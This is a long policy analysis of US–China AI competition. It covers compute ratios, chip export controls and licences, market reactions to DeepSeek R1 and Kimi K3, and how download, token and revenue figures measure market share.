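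Controls on shipments depend on where chips are located, which is how the ratio of 11 counts them. The new rule instead depends on the nationality of the user, the basis for the ratio of 8.1. If the rule worked perfectly, Chinese companies would lose most of their chips abroad and the ratio by user would rise from 8.1 towards 11. Some gap would remain because of data centres outside China that stay under the limit, the exempt recommender systems and any licences that BIS grants.

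Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Total loss is the extreme case, and Moonshot has reason to stress the harm to anyone who might soften the rental rule. The forecast is still useful because outsiders will be able to check it against the dates of the company's next Kimi releases.

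### The case for compute as the deciding measure

Lennart Heim argued in 2025 that people should expect Chinese models to match American ones from time to time. In his view, the American advantage lies in total compute, which determines how many people and AI agents a country can serve as well as how good its best model is. Someone who looks only at test scores would miss this advantage, because a test needs very little compute to run.

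Parrack argues that when AI does more of the work, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, which speeds up research. It can also put more AI workers into the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. One good idea from a rival might erase a research lead of a few months, but a ninefold lead in compute would take years of building to match.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, places Anthropic among those who believe that AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help. Anthropic concludes that the United States has a limited window in which its compute lead matters most, and that any delay in tightening controls risks giving the lead away. It also argues that if such AI is dangerous enough to justify limits on how fast American companies develop it, the United States can accept those limits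 only if China slows down too. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in tighter controls, while Nvidia has an interest in looser ones because it sells chips.

Parrack objects to this use of national totals because China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies continued to compete. Suppose the ratio by user is 8.1 and the largest American developer has a quarter of its country's compute. A Chinese project with all of China's compute would then face a rival with only about twice as much compute. China's government has made no concerted effort to do this, but the ratios don't rule it out.

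Chips also remain useful after newer ones replace them. IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used Nvidia's Hopper generation, such as the H100 and H200, which Nvidia had already replaced. Developers have continued to use earlier generations for frontier training for about four years. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. People who consider compute decisive therefore object to selling China older chips as well as new ones.

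### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Opponents of the controls accept that compute is important but think restricting it backfires. Rhodium Group attributes this view to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, and others in the technology industry. They argue that tighter controls push China to develop its own chips sooner and waste the chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia become guaranteed customers for Huawei, whose engineers then learn from producing more chips and solving those customers' problems.

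The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, also questions whether controls can work for long, citing smuggling, uneven enforcement by allies, rivals' ability to find workarounds and the cost to American companies. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, sees risks in both denial and conditional sales. Denial may encourage Chinese companies to get better results from fewer chips, while conditional sales could mean that American companies finance the Chinese technology meant to replace theirs.

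The controls cannot explain all of China's effort to build its own chip industry. Beijing set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the rules of October 2022, and has since tried to do without American chips even when it could buy some. Rhodium Group describes this as self-denial. People disagree about how much faster the industry has grown because of the controls. Nobody can observe how it would have grown without them, and the companies that know most about its progress seldom publish reliable figures.

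Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much the answer matters. In one, President Trump takes a transactional approach and Chinese companies rent American compute through the large American cloud companies. In the other, the administration and Congress enforce controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. Rhodium Group calculated each scenario for both a weak and a strong expansion of China's chip production. Its ratio compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

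| American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If China's chip industry grows at the same speed whatever Washington does, strict controls leave the United States much further ahead in 2030 than sales would. The ratio of American to Chinese computing power would be 17 instead of 5 if Chinese growth is slow, and 5 instead of 3 if it is fast. According to the strongest version of the self-reliance argument, however, strict controls cause the fast growth and sales prevent it. The ratio would then be 5 under either policy. Strict controls would give the United States a larger lead than sales in 2027 but the same lead by 2030, and China's chip industry would no longer need American suppliers.

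That version probably overstates the effect of American policy, given how long Beijing has been trying to build such an industry. But if the controls speed up that effort even somewhat, the gain in 2030 will be smaller than the table suggests. The ratio of 12 in 2027 matters most to someone who thinks the next three years will settle the race, while someone who expects a longer contest needs to know what China will be able to make by 2030. That can't be learned by counting the chips now in its data centres.

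## DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, two releases that shook markets

Many investors expected the American advantage in chips to produce a lasting lead in models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled them by releasing R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of the US App Store, and Nvidia reportedly lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. People called the release a "Sputnik moment" and a "wake-up call".

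The comparison with Sputnik is apt because in both cases people drew conclusions that the evidence did not support. In 1957 one visible Soviet success led Americans to believe in a missile gap that did not exist. In 2025 a chart position and a training cost led many people to believe that American companies had lost their advantage, although neither number measured that advantage.

### First place in the App Store

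Charts of free apps rank them mainly by recent downloads, not total users. An established product can fall behind on such a chart because most of the people who want it already have it. Suppose one chatbot has 100 million users and gains 100,000 a day, while a newcomer has 1 million and gains 300,000 a day. The newcomer ranks higher, but after ten days it has 4 million users and the older chatbot has 101 million.

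First place also depends on what else people are downloading that week, and download counts don't measure whether people open the app again. First place is a weaker sign of national standing than the weekly user counts that governments and companies now quote. It did show that Americans were willing to try a Chinese chatbot, which was less obvious before R1.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The figure that most alarmed investors was a training cost of about $5.6 million, which covered the final training run of V3, a DeepSeek model that came before R1. It is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran and an assumed rental price per chip-hour. At $2 an hour, for example, $5.6 million pays for 2.8 million chip-hours, or 2,000 chips running for a little over eight weeks.

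This is a fair way to compare the efficiency of two training runs, because it gives the same answer whether a developer rents or owns its chips, but it is a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend. The sum excluded earlier research, failed runs, staff and the purchase of hardware. If the 2,000 chips in the example cost $30,000 each, buying them would cost $60 million, more than ten times the rental bill, not including buildings and engineers.

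The mistake was to compare this number, the marginal cost of one run, with the budgets of American companies. Those budgets fund whole businesses, including years of research and data centres that serve hundreds of millions of people. DeepSeek's founder had complained in 2024 of a chip shortage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that R1 had made large numbers of chips unnecessary.

A model that was cheap to train is not necessarily cheap to use. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on cost, performance, security and adoption. It also reports that DeepSeek's products were contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models. People were evidently choosing them for reasons that CAISI's tests did not capture, such as the freedom to download and change them.

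American technology shares soon recovered after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced new investments worth many billions of dollars, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal article.

### Policy after R1

The evidence linking R1 to Washington's actions on Chinese AI in the following months is stronger for some actions than for others. The clearest case is the bans on DeepSeek's app on government devices, which state and federal authorities introduced in 2025, because they name the product. But these bans address the security of official data, a concern that would apply equally if V3 had cost far more to train.

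The licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 is harder to attribute to R1. Chinese developers had done well with the chips they were allowed to buy, and three months after R1's release the US government restricted the best of those chips. But BIS had been tightening its chip rules in stages since well before R1, and the H20 was the obvious next step. R1 may have hastened the restriction, but the timing doesn't prove it.

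The "Winning the Race" plan of July 2025 asked for evaluations of Chinese frontier models in general, but readers would naturally think of DeepSeek, the best-known developer of such models. Opponents of California's SB 1047 had argued in 2024, before R1's release, that regulation would hand China the lead, and R1 gave them a better example.

The government was more hesitant about punishing DeepSeek itself. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. In June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). A month later another Chinese company caused the next market shock.

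### The release of Kimi K3

Yang Zhilin's company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and described it in *Kimi K3* (2026) as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. The next day, China's leader, Xi Jinping, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a call for global cooperation on AI. In *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*, O'Brien (2026) thought the timing was probably not a coincidence.

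K3 surprised people partly because it came sooner than they had expected. According to Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, many observers, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had thought a Chinese model so close to the best American ones was another six months away. Elon Musk had suggested one would arrive in the first quarter of 2027. In April, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind.

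Claims about K3's quality rested on measures that did not quite agree. Moonshot reported that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then perhaps the most capable public model, and substantially better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that rates models, ranked K3 third, behind both. Arena, a website where people vote on two anonymous models' answers, ranked K3 first at front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, saw this as the moment when open Chinese models began to surpass closed American ones.

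Headlines focused on the most favourable of these results. A day after the release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) opened by declaring that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Its main evidence was the front-end coding result and Arena's broader text ranking, where K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, which Fable 5 had replaced as Anthropic's flagship in June. Further down, the article mentioned that OpenAI and Anthropic were working on newer systems that could restore some of the lead. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", citing new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, which owns the newspaper that published the article.

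Until Moonshot published K3's parameters on 27 July, eleven days after the launch, outsiders could use the model only through the company's own services and could not inspect it or run it themselves. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on the first day that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably K3 handled real work, but the next day's headline left out that caution.

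### How much of the selloff was about K3

Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported that K3's capabilities had caused a selloff of American technology shares reminiscent of the DeepSeek shock. The dates support a weaker claim. 金融界's *美股“AI信仰”遭遇严峻考验* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, records that on 16 July, the day K3 came out, the main index of American-listed chip companies fell 4.29 percent and closed more than 22 percent below its June peak. The index was therefore already more than 18 percent below that peak before the day of K3's release.

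People in finance had other explanations for Thursday's losses. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, had raised its planned investment for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, which made investors wonder how long such spending could last. Shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, had fallen after reports that its new Gemini model was months late. ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026) attributed Friday's losses to TSMC's spending plans, traders taking profits after a long rise and a possible increase in interest rates, and did not mention K3.

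K3 probably did make Friday's losses worse, as Gordon thought, but where those losses fell did not fit a story about China beating America.

| Share or index | Change on Friday 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Z.ai, a Chinese rival of Moonshot | almost -30% |
| SoftBank, which investors often treat as a proxy for OpenAI | -9.0% |
| TSMC | -7% |
| Nvidia | -2.21% |
| Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in American technology companies | -1.4% |

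The first three figures come from Gordon and the others from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). ABC News reported that TSMC fell just over 3 percent, probably because it was tracking the company's New York shares rather than its Taipei shares.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had by far the largest loss. According to The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment*, Goldman Sachs attributed the fall in shares of Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, to worries about prices and about how long any Chinese company could keep its lead over the others. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot had each held that lead at some point since April. Investors appear to have seen K3 largely as a threat to Moonshot's Chinese competitors, a possibility that descriptions of a two-country race leave out.

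*Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) quotes Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading company IG, on an even larger and less reliable figure, a $314 billion fall in IG's valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company's shares traded on an exchange, so the figure reflects a change in estimates, whereas Nvidia's loss in January 2025 was a change in the price at which people were buying and selling its shares.

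### What people had learned since 2025

The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response to Kimi K3 an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one after DeepSeek's release, though he thought K3 did threaten the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Others pointed out that American shares had recovered the last time.

The discussion had also moved from what a model cost to train to what it cost to use, which matters more to customers. Moonshot charged $15 for a million output tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes, from K3, while Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Fable 5. Bank of America's analysts put K3 at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Those are large discounts, but Moonshot was starting to charge for being at the frontier. K3 was the most expensive Chinese model so far, at about 17 times the price of DeepSeek's V4, which cost 87 cents for a million output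 tokens.

Even so, the exaggeration of 2025 continued in a new form. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), the technology specialist Alvin Graylin said that Chinese companies were building comparable models for a tenth of the cost and selling them at a tenth of the price. K3's listed price was three tenths of Fable 5's. We can't infer what Moonshot spent on building K3 from its low price, because Chinese developers accept thin profit margins to win customers.

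K3 is also expensive to run, even though it is an open model. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* describes a design that activates only a small part of the network at a time, effectively 16 of 896 groups of parameters. This saves computation, but the operator still needs enough fast memory to hold all 2.8 trillion parameters. *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026) quotes an analyst, Weinbach, who said that running it well takes Nvidia racks costing $4 million to $6 million each. In his view K3 "doesn't really change anything" about the economics of compute. In January 2025 many investors had concluded that R1 did change those economics, and they sold Nvidia shares. After K3's release, Nvidia fell by about 2 percent.

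### Washington's response

The first political use of K3 was to argue against US regulation. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote on 17 July, "This is how you lose the AI race". He blamed bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests.

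K3 is weak evidence for Sacks's argument. Moonshot presumably began training a model of that size well before most of those measures were proposed, so they can hardly explain why it caught up when it did. His stronger point is that American regulators cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's parameters, and any approval process would bind only one side. Whether that is a reason to have no process depends on how dangerous the models are, and K3's rank on a coding leaderboard does not show that.

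The following week, on 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table". President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models.

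Officials avoided condemning open models or distillation in general. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to large-scale, covert copying. American companies had reason to want that distinction. Cursor, a popular coding tool, had acknowledged that one of its main products ran on an earlier Kimi model, and the delivery company DoorDash was using Kimi for its simpler tasks.

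China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and argued that distillation was common practice in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from his company's systems. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, credited K3 mainly to Moonshot's talent, infrastructure and resources.

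If Kratsios meant Fable 5, which was released in June, Moonshot had at most about six weeks to copy from it before K3 came out, enough time to improve a nearly finished model but hardly enough to build one. However, Anthropic had accused Moonshot in February of distilling earlier Claude models, and those could have contributed more. To the extent that the charge is true, K3's scores overstate what Moonshot could have done without American models, and a country's best score then partly reflects its rival's work.

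On 23 July CAISI and its British counterpart released the results of a joint test of K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which found it significantly less capable than other frontier models. NIST acknowledges that this result is less certain than the others in the comparison because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Cyberattacks have obvious military relevance, but the test got far less attention than the ranking for building web pages.

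Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a chip that American companies may not sell to Chinese firms, and of using other servers in Thailand (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Moonshot, which is also a partner of Huawei, had not said what hardware it used. If Kratsios was right, K3 was evidence of gaps in the export controls, not of China's ability to manage without American chips. Nvidia's chief executive argued for embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it, which would also let his company sell more chips.

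Buying the servers would have broken the export rules of the time. It is less clear whether using chips in Thailand would have, because the rules did not cover rented chips until November 2026. The week the rules changed, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips of the same generation in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

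## Share of the world market as the test of winning

In June 2025, David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, told an Amazon conference in Washington that the United States would have won the AI race if American technology was "say, 80 percent of global compute" in five years, according to MeriTalk. That September, Sriram Krishnan, who worked under Sacks at the White House, said in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) that "the metric is market share", meaning how much of the world uses the American "stack" of chips, models and applications. In July 2026, Sacks called it "concerning" that Kimi K3 had come first on a coding leaderboard, Axios reported, although leaderboards do not measure market share.

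Nvidia promotes the same test. It controls roughly 85 percent of the world market for graphics processing units, the chips developers use to train frontier models, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). On an August 2025 earnings call transcribed by AlphaStreet, the company said that America's stack could become the world's standard if it competed globally for every developer. In April 2026 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

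### From customers to dependence

The reasoning starts with CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use to program the company's chips. Moving their programs to a Huawei chip takes time and often makes them slower. As more developers use CUDA, the next customer finds more ready-made code and trained engineers, which is another reason to buy from Nvidia. Nvidia's sales then pay for research into its next chip, while Huawei has fewer customers and so earns and learns less.

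The argument also extends to governments. A country whose banks, hospitals and ministries run on American chips and models needs American companies for replacements, updates and support, which Washington could threaten to withhold. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* compares this with an earlier contest over satellite communications, in which infrastructure became a means of "organizing international dependence and influence".

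But dependence also gives a government a reason to look for another supplier. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, according to Brookings, yet Chinese makers supplied nearly 41 percent of that market in 2025. American controls and Beijing's drive for self-reliance caused much of the change, so customers did not necessarily want to leave, but Nvidia's CUDA software was not enough to keep them once both governments intervened. Huawei has since made its newest chips more compatible with CUDA, which makes switching easier.

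In the same speech, Sacks also called for a "large compute differential" between the United States and China. That aim is compatible with gaining market share when an American company sells chips to Brazil, but the two conflict when it sells them to China.

### Orders and licences

The Trump administration applied the market-share standard first to the rest of the world. On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, Trump signed an order on exporting the American AI technology stack. It directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers. Selected packages can receive federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic support.

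In the same month the government began licensing sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, three months after restricting them. In August it announced that Nvidia and its American rival AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they paid it 15 percent of the proceeds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 sales by calling the chip only Nvidia's "fourth-best" (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*). Axios pointed out that the payment took money from the companies whose market share the White House wanted to raise.

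Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China that quarter, according to Fortune (2025). By mid-September Beijing had told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Krishnan had argued that American sales slow Huawei's progress by depriving it of revenue. Axios suggested that Beijing might have taken this argument seriously.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly six times the H20's processing power, in return for a 25 percent payment. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department put this into practice with a rule under which officials consider each application separately (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Applicants must show that the sale won't reduce the supply for American customers, and Chinese buyers may purchase at most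 half as many H200s as buyers in the United States. Eight days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such exports (Roll Call, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the licences, pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The scale of the requests and approvals became public only in November 2026, when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released confidential records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the government had approved more than 879,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists 75,000 Nvidia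 chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

Few of these chips had arrived. The records, dated May 2026, list the sales as "Approved, not shipped", and in July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then Beijing was the main obstacle. In August it let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

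AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 percent of the $108 billion in revenue Nvidia had forecast. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 reportedly sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld permission for large imports. If an H200 costs about $25,000, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stored chips as sales or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

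On 17 November Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Nvidia therefore entered December 2026 with unused licences. A year after Trump's announcement, his policy had produced many approvals but little market share in China.

### How a sale can raise the share and shrink the lead

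Suppose the United States has 1,000 units of compute, all on American chips. China has 100 units, 60 on American chips and 40 on Chinese ones. An American company then sells China chips that add another 100 units.

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the United States | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Compute in China | 100 | 200 |
| American chips' share of compute in China | 60% | 80% |
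| American chips' share of compute in both countries | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | 10 | 5 |

The sale is a success by market share, but it halves the American lead in compute. If the company sold 900 units instead of 100, American chips would make up 98 percent of the total and the two countries would have equal compute. Sacks's 80 percent threshold would not reflect either change in compute, because an American chip in Beijing counts the same as one in Texas.

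The example assumes that the American chips add to what China would otherwise have had. Krishnan's point about Huawei's revenue matters if the American chips replace Chinese ones instead. In the extreme case, Chinese companies would otherwise have bought 100 units from Huawei. China then has 200 units with or without the sale, so the sale does not reduce the American lead, and it raises the American share of China's compute from 30 to 80 percent.

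How closely that case matches reality depends on how many chips China can make. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) argues that Chinese chipmakers cannot meet domestic demand, and that Beijing will reserve customers for them whatever the US sells. The House Select Committee on China (2025) similarly wrote to Lutnick, in a letter about the H200, that Huawei could meet domestic demand only by illegally procuring chips from Taiwan.

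A rough calculation supports them. The Institute's figures imply that an H200 has about a quarter of the processing power of a B300, so 600,000 H200s equal about 150,000 B300s. That is near the top of the Institute's range for Huawei's total 2026 production. Brookings reports that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest chips this year, but Feith (2026) writes in *AI and the American Dream* that this chip is still behind Nvidia's H100. Even if the chip matched the H100, 750,000 would equal fewer than 190,000 B300s. Large sales of H200s would therefore mostly have added to China's compute.

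*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) estimates that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China in 2026 with no exports or smuggling, but less than seven times as much with unlimited H200 sales. The Institute wrongly expected Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips to be brief or to narrow. Beijing was still holding back large imports thirteen months later.

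Phillips-Robins and Tan accept that the administration wants to sell chips, and propose using the ratio of total compute to decide how many. They suggest a target of perhaps 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below their estimate of the current ratio, and would allow only chips about as good as those China already makes in quantity. They calculate that the January rule could permit up to 2 million H200s. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wants to allow sales only while the ratio is at least 10 to 1.

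Under Moolenaar's proposal, companies could sell China only enough compute to bring its total to one tenth of the American total. If the United States has 1,500 units and China has 120, companies could sell 30. But if officials have underestimated China's compute and it really has 150 units, companies should sell nothing. Errors of this size are likely. The administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Phillips-Robins and Tan add that with yearly estimates, as Moolenaar suggests, one mistake could affect a year's worth of orders.

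### Chips and models counted apart

American companies design nearly all the AI chips now in data centres, so by Sacks's measure the United States has already won. The result is different for models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick et al., November 2026) describes how American-owned data centres rent capacity to companies that offer Chinese models to users around the world. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offered DeepSeek's latest model.

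If a bank in Nairobi uses a DeepSeek model that Amazon runs on Nvidia chips, each answer adds to the American share of chips and cloud services and to the Chinese share of models. The November 2026 rule on rented chips does not change this, because the company renting the chips is not Chinese. Bresnick and co-authors conclude that success at one layer of the stack is undermining Washington's goals at another.

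Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who spoke at the same event as Krishnan, argued that selling chips to China defeats the aim of increasing market share for the whole stack, because Chinese developers can use even older American chips to improve models that compete with American ones. Feith told the Senate that high chip sales in China could weaken the wider American position by helping Chinese cloud companies expand into other countries.

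The result also depends on what the stack includes. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* includes everything from raw materials and energy to phones and other devices, so makers of gas turbines and telecom equipment count. Rhodium Group measures each layer separately. A single percentage for the whole stack would require weighting the layers, and there are no agreed weights.

### What download counts include

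China leads in model downloads, but these counts leave out ChatGPT and Claude because people can download only open-weight models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) track about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. They found that Chinese models passed American ones in the summer of 2025 and had reached 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026, or 56 percent of the total. American models had 723 million, or 35 percent, and European models had 163 million.

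Other counts give smaller shares. Hugging Face (2026) puts Chinese models at 41 percent of downloads over the past year. A Stanford analysis reported by The Decoder gives China 17.1 percent and the United States 15.8 percent for the year to August 2025. The Stanford figure is lower partly because its period ended just as China took the lead, but the counts also divide by different totals. Hugging Face attributes about half of all downloads to models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear country. Lambert and Brand follow prominent models and assign each to the country where its developer is headquartered, so few of the downloads they count have no assigned country.

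The largest download counts come from Alibaba, whose Qwen models account for most of China's lead. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's figure of more than 3 billion downloads in six months beside 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) explains that the 3 billion is a cumulative total across all platforms, including China's ModelScope, while the American figures cover only Hugging Face in 2026. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads that year, which is almost five times Google's figure, not seven times, as in Fortune's comparison.

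Download counts also measure use poorly. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download, so a test program that fetches a small model every hour adds about 720 downloads a month even if nobody reads its answers, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for a million customers adds one. This method favors small models most, and those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of all downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as six competing developers combined, including Moonshot and OpenAI.

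Lambert and Brand therefore also compared models with others of similar size. Among large models, two American models, from OpenAI and Nvidia, had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer than expected. China's lead is thus widest among small models, which people can run on ordinary hardware. Lambert and Brand still find that the available usage data follow the same overall trend as downloads.

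### Tokens and foreign users

Krishnan suggested measuring market share by the tokens that each country's models process, though he admitted this would be difficult. Token counts come closer to measuring real use, because models process tokens only when someone makes a request. The best public source of token data is OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of open-model tokens there rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026.

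OpenRouter supplied figures for only the ten most used open models each month, so the total excludes closed models. If open models handled 30 percent of all tokens on the service, for example, a 72.7 percent share of their tokens would be about 22 percent of the total. OpenRouter's data also covers only its own customers, which leaves out people who use ChatGPT in a browser, companies that buy directly from Anthropic and anyone who runs Qwen on their own computers. The first two omissions undercount the use of American models, while the third mostly undercounts the use of Chinese ones.

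Evidence for Africa and Asia is thinner. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress that teams "from Japan to Africa" were building on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that Chinese cloud companies were expanding in emerging markets, but he gave no figures for either. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft relies mainly on data from its own products, and many Africans go online only by phone, where it has less data. Its estimate also excludes people who use a Chinese model through a local company's app rather than DeepSeek's own service.

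### Revenue and influence

A large share of tokens can bring in a small share of revenue. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $50 from the American model Fable 5 and 87 cents from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. If V4 produced 70 million of every 100 million output tokens and Fable 5 produced the rest, V4 would earn about $61 and Fable 5 $1,500, so V4 would receive only 4 percent of the revenue. At Kimi K3's price of $15, the same share of tokens would bring in 41 percent, so the result depends heavily on which Chinese model people choose.

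Market share measured by use overstates what Chinese developers earn when another company runs their models, since customers then pay the host. Bresnick and co-authors write that such use still generates some direct revenue for the developers. Brookings judges that American companies have been far more successful commercially because most of their best models are available only for a fee.

Influence is harder to infer from market share. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) argues that wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which leads to more adoption. Developers also build on the models they download, and by February 2026, 70 percent of new models adapted from an existing one were based on a Chinese model. This gives Chinese companies some influence over the technical choices of developers abroad, and a model's training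 can affect how it answers political questions.

Leading in open-model downloads gives a company little of the leverage that Sacks's reasoning implies. Nvidia can stop shipping chips and Amazon can close an account, but Alibaba cannot take back a model that someone has already downloaded. It can only withhold the next one, and users can switch models much more easily than they can replace a data centre full of chips. They have switched repeatedly. Mistral, a French company, led open-model downloads after ChatGPT appeared, then Meta did, then Alibaba, and each time the leader's region had more than half of the total. On OpenRouter, Meta's models accounted for 37.4 percent of open-model tokens in January 2025, but a year later none were among the top ten models.

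## A gap of 2.7 percent or of eight months

People can change models easily, so a country's share of use depends partly on how good its best models are. In spring 2026, Stanford HAI put the American lead at 2.7 percent, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The two figures come from different tests, and converting a percentage gap in scores into months requires knowing how fast scores rise.

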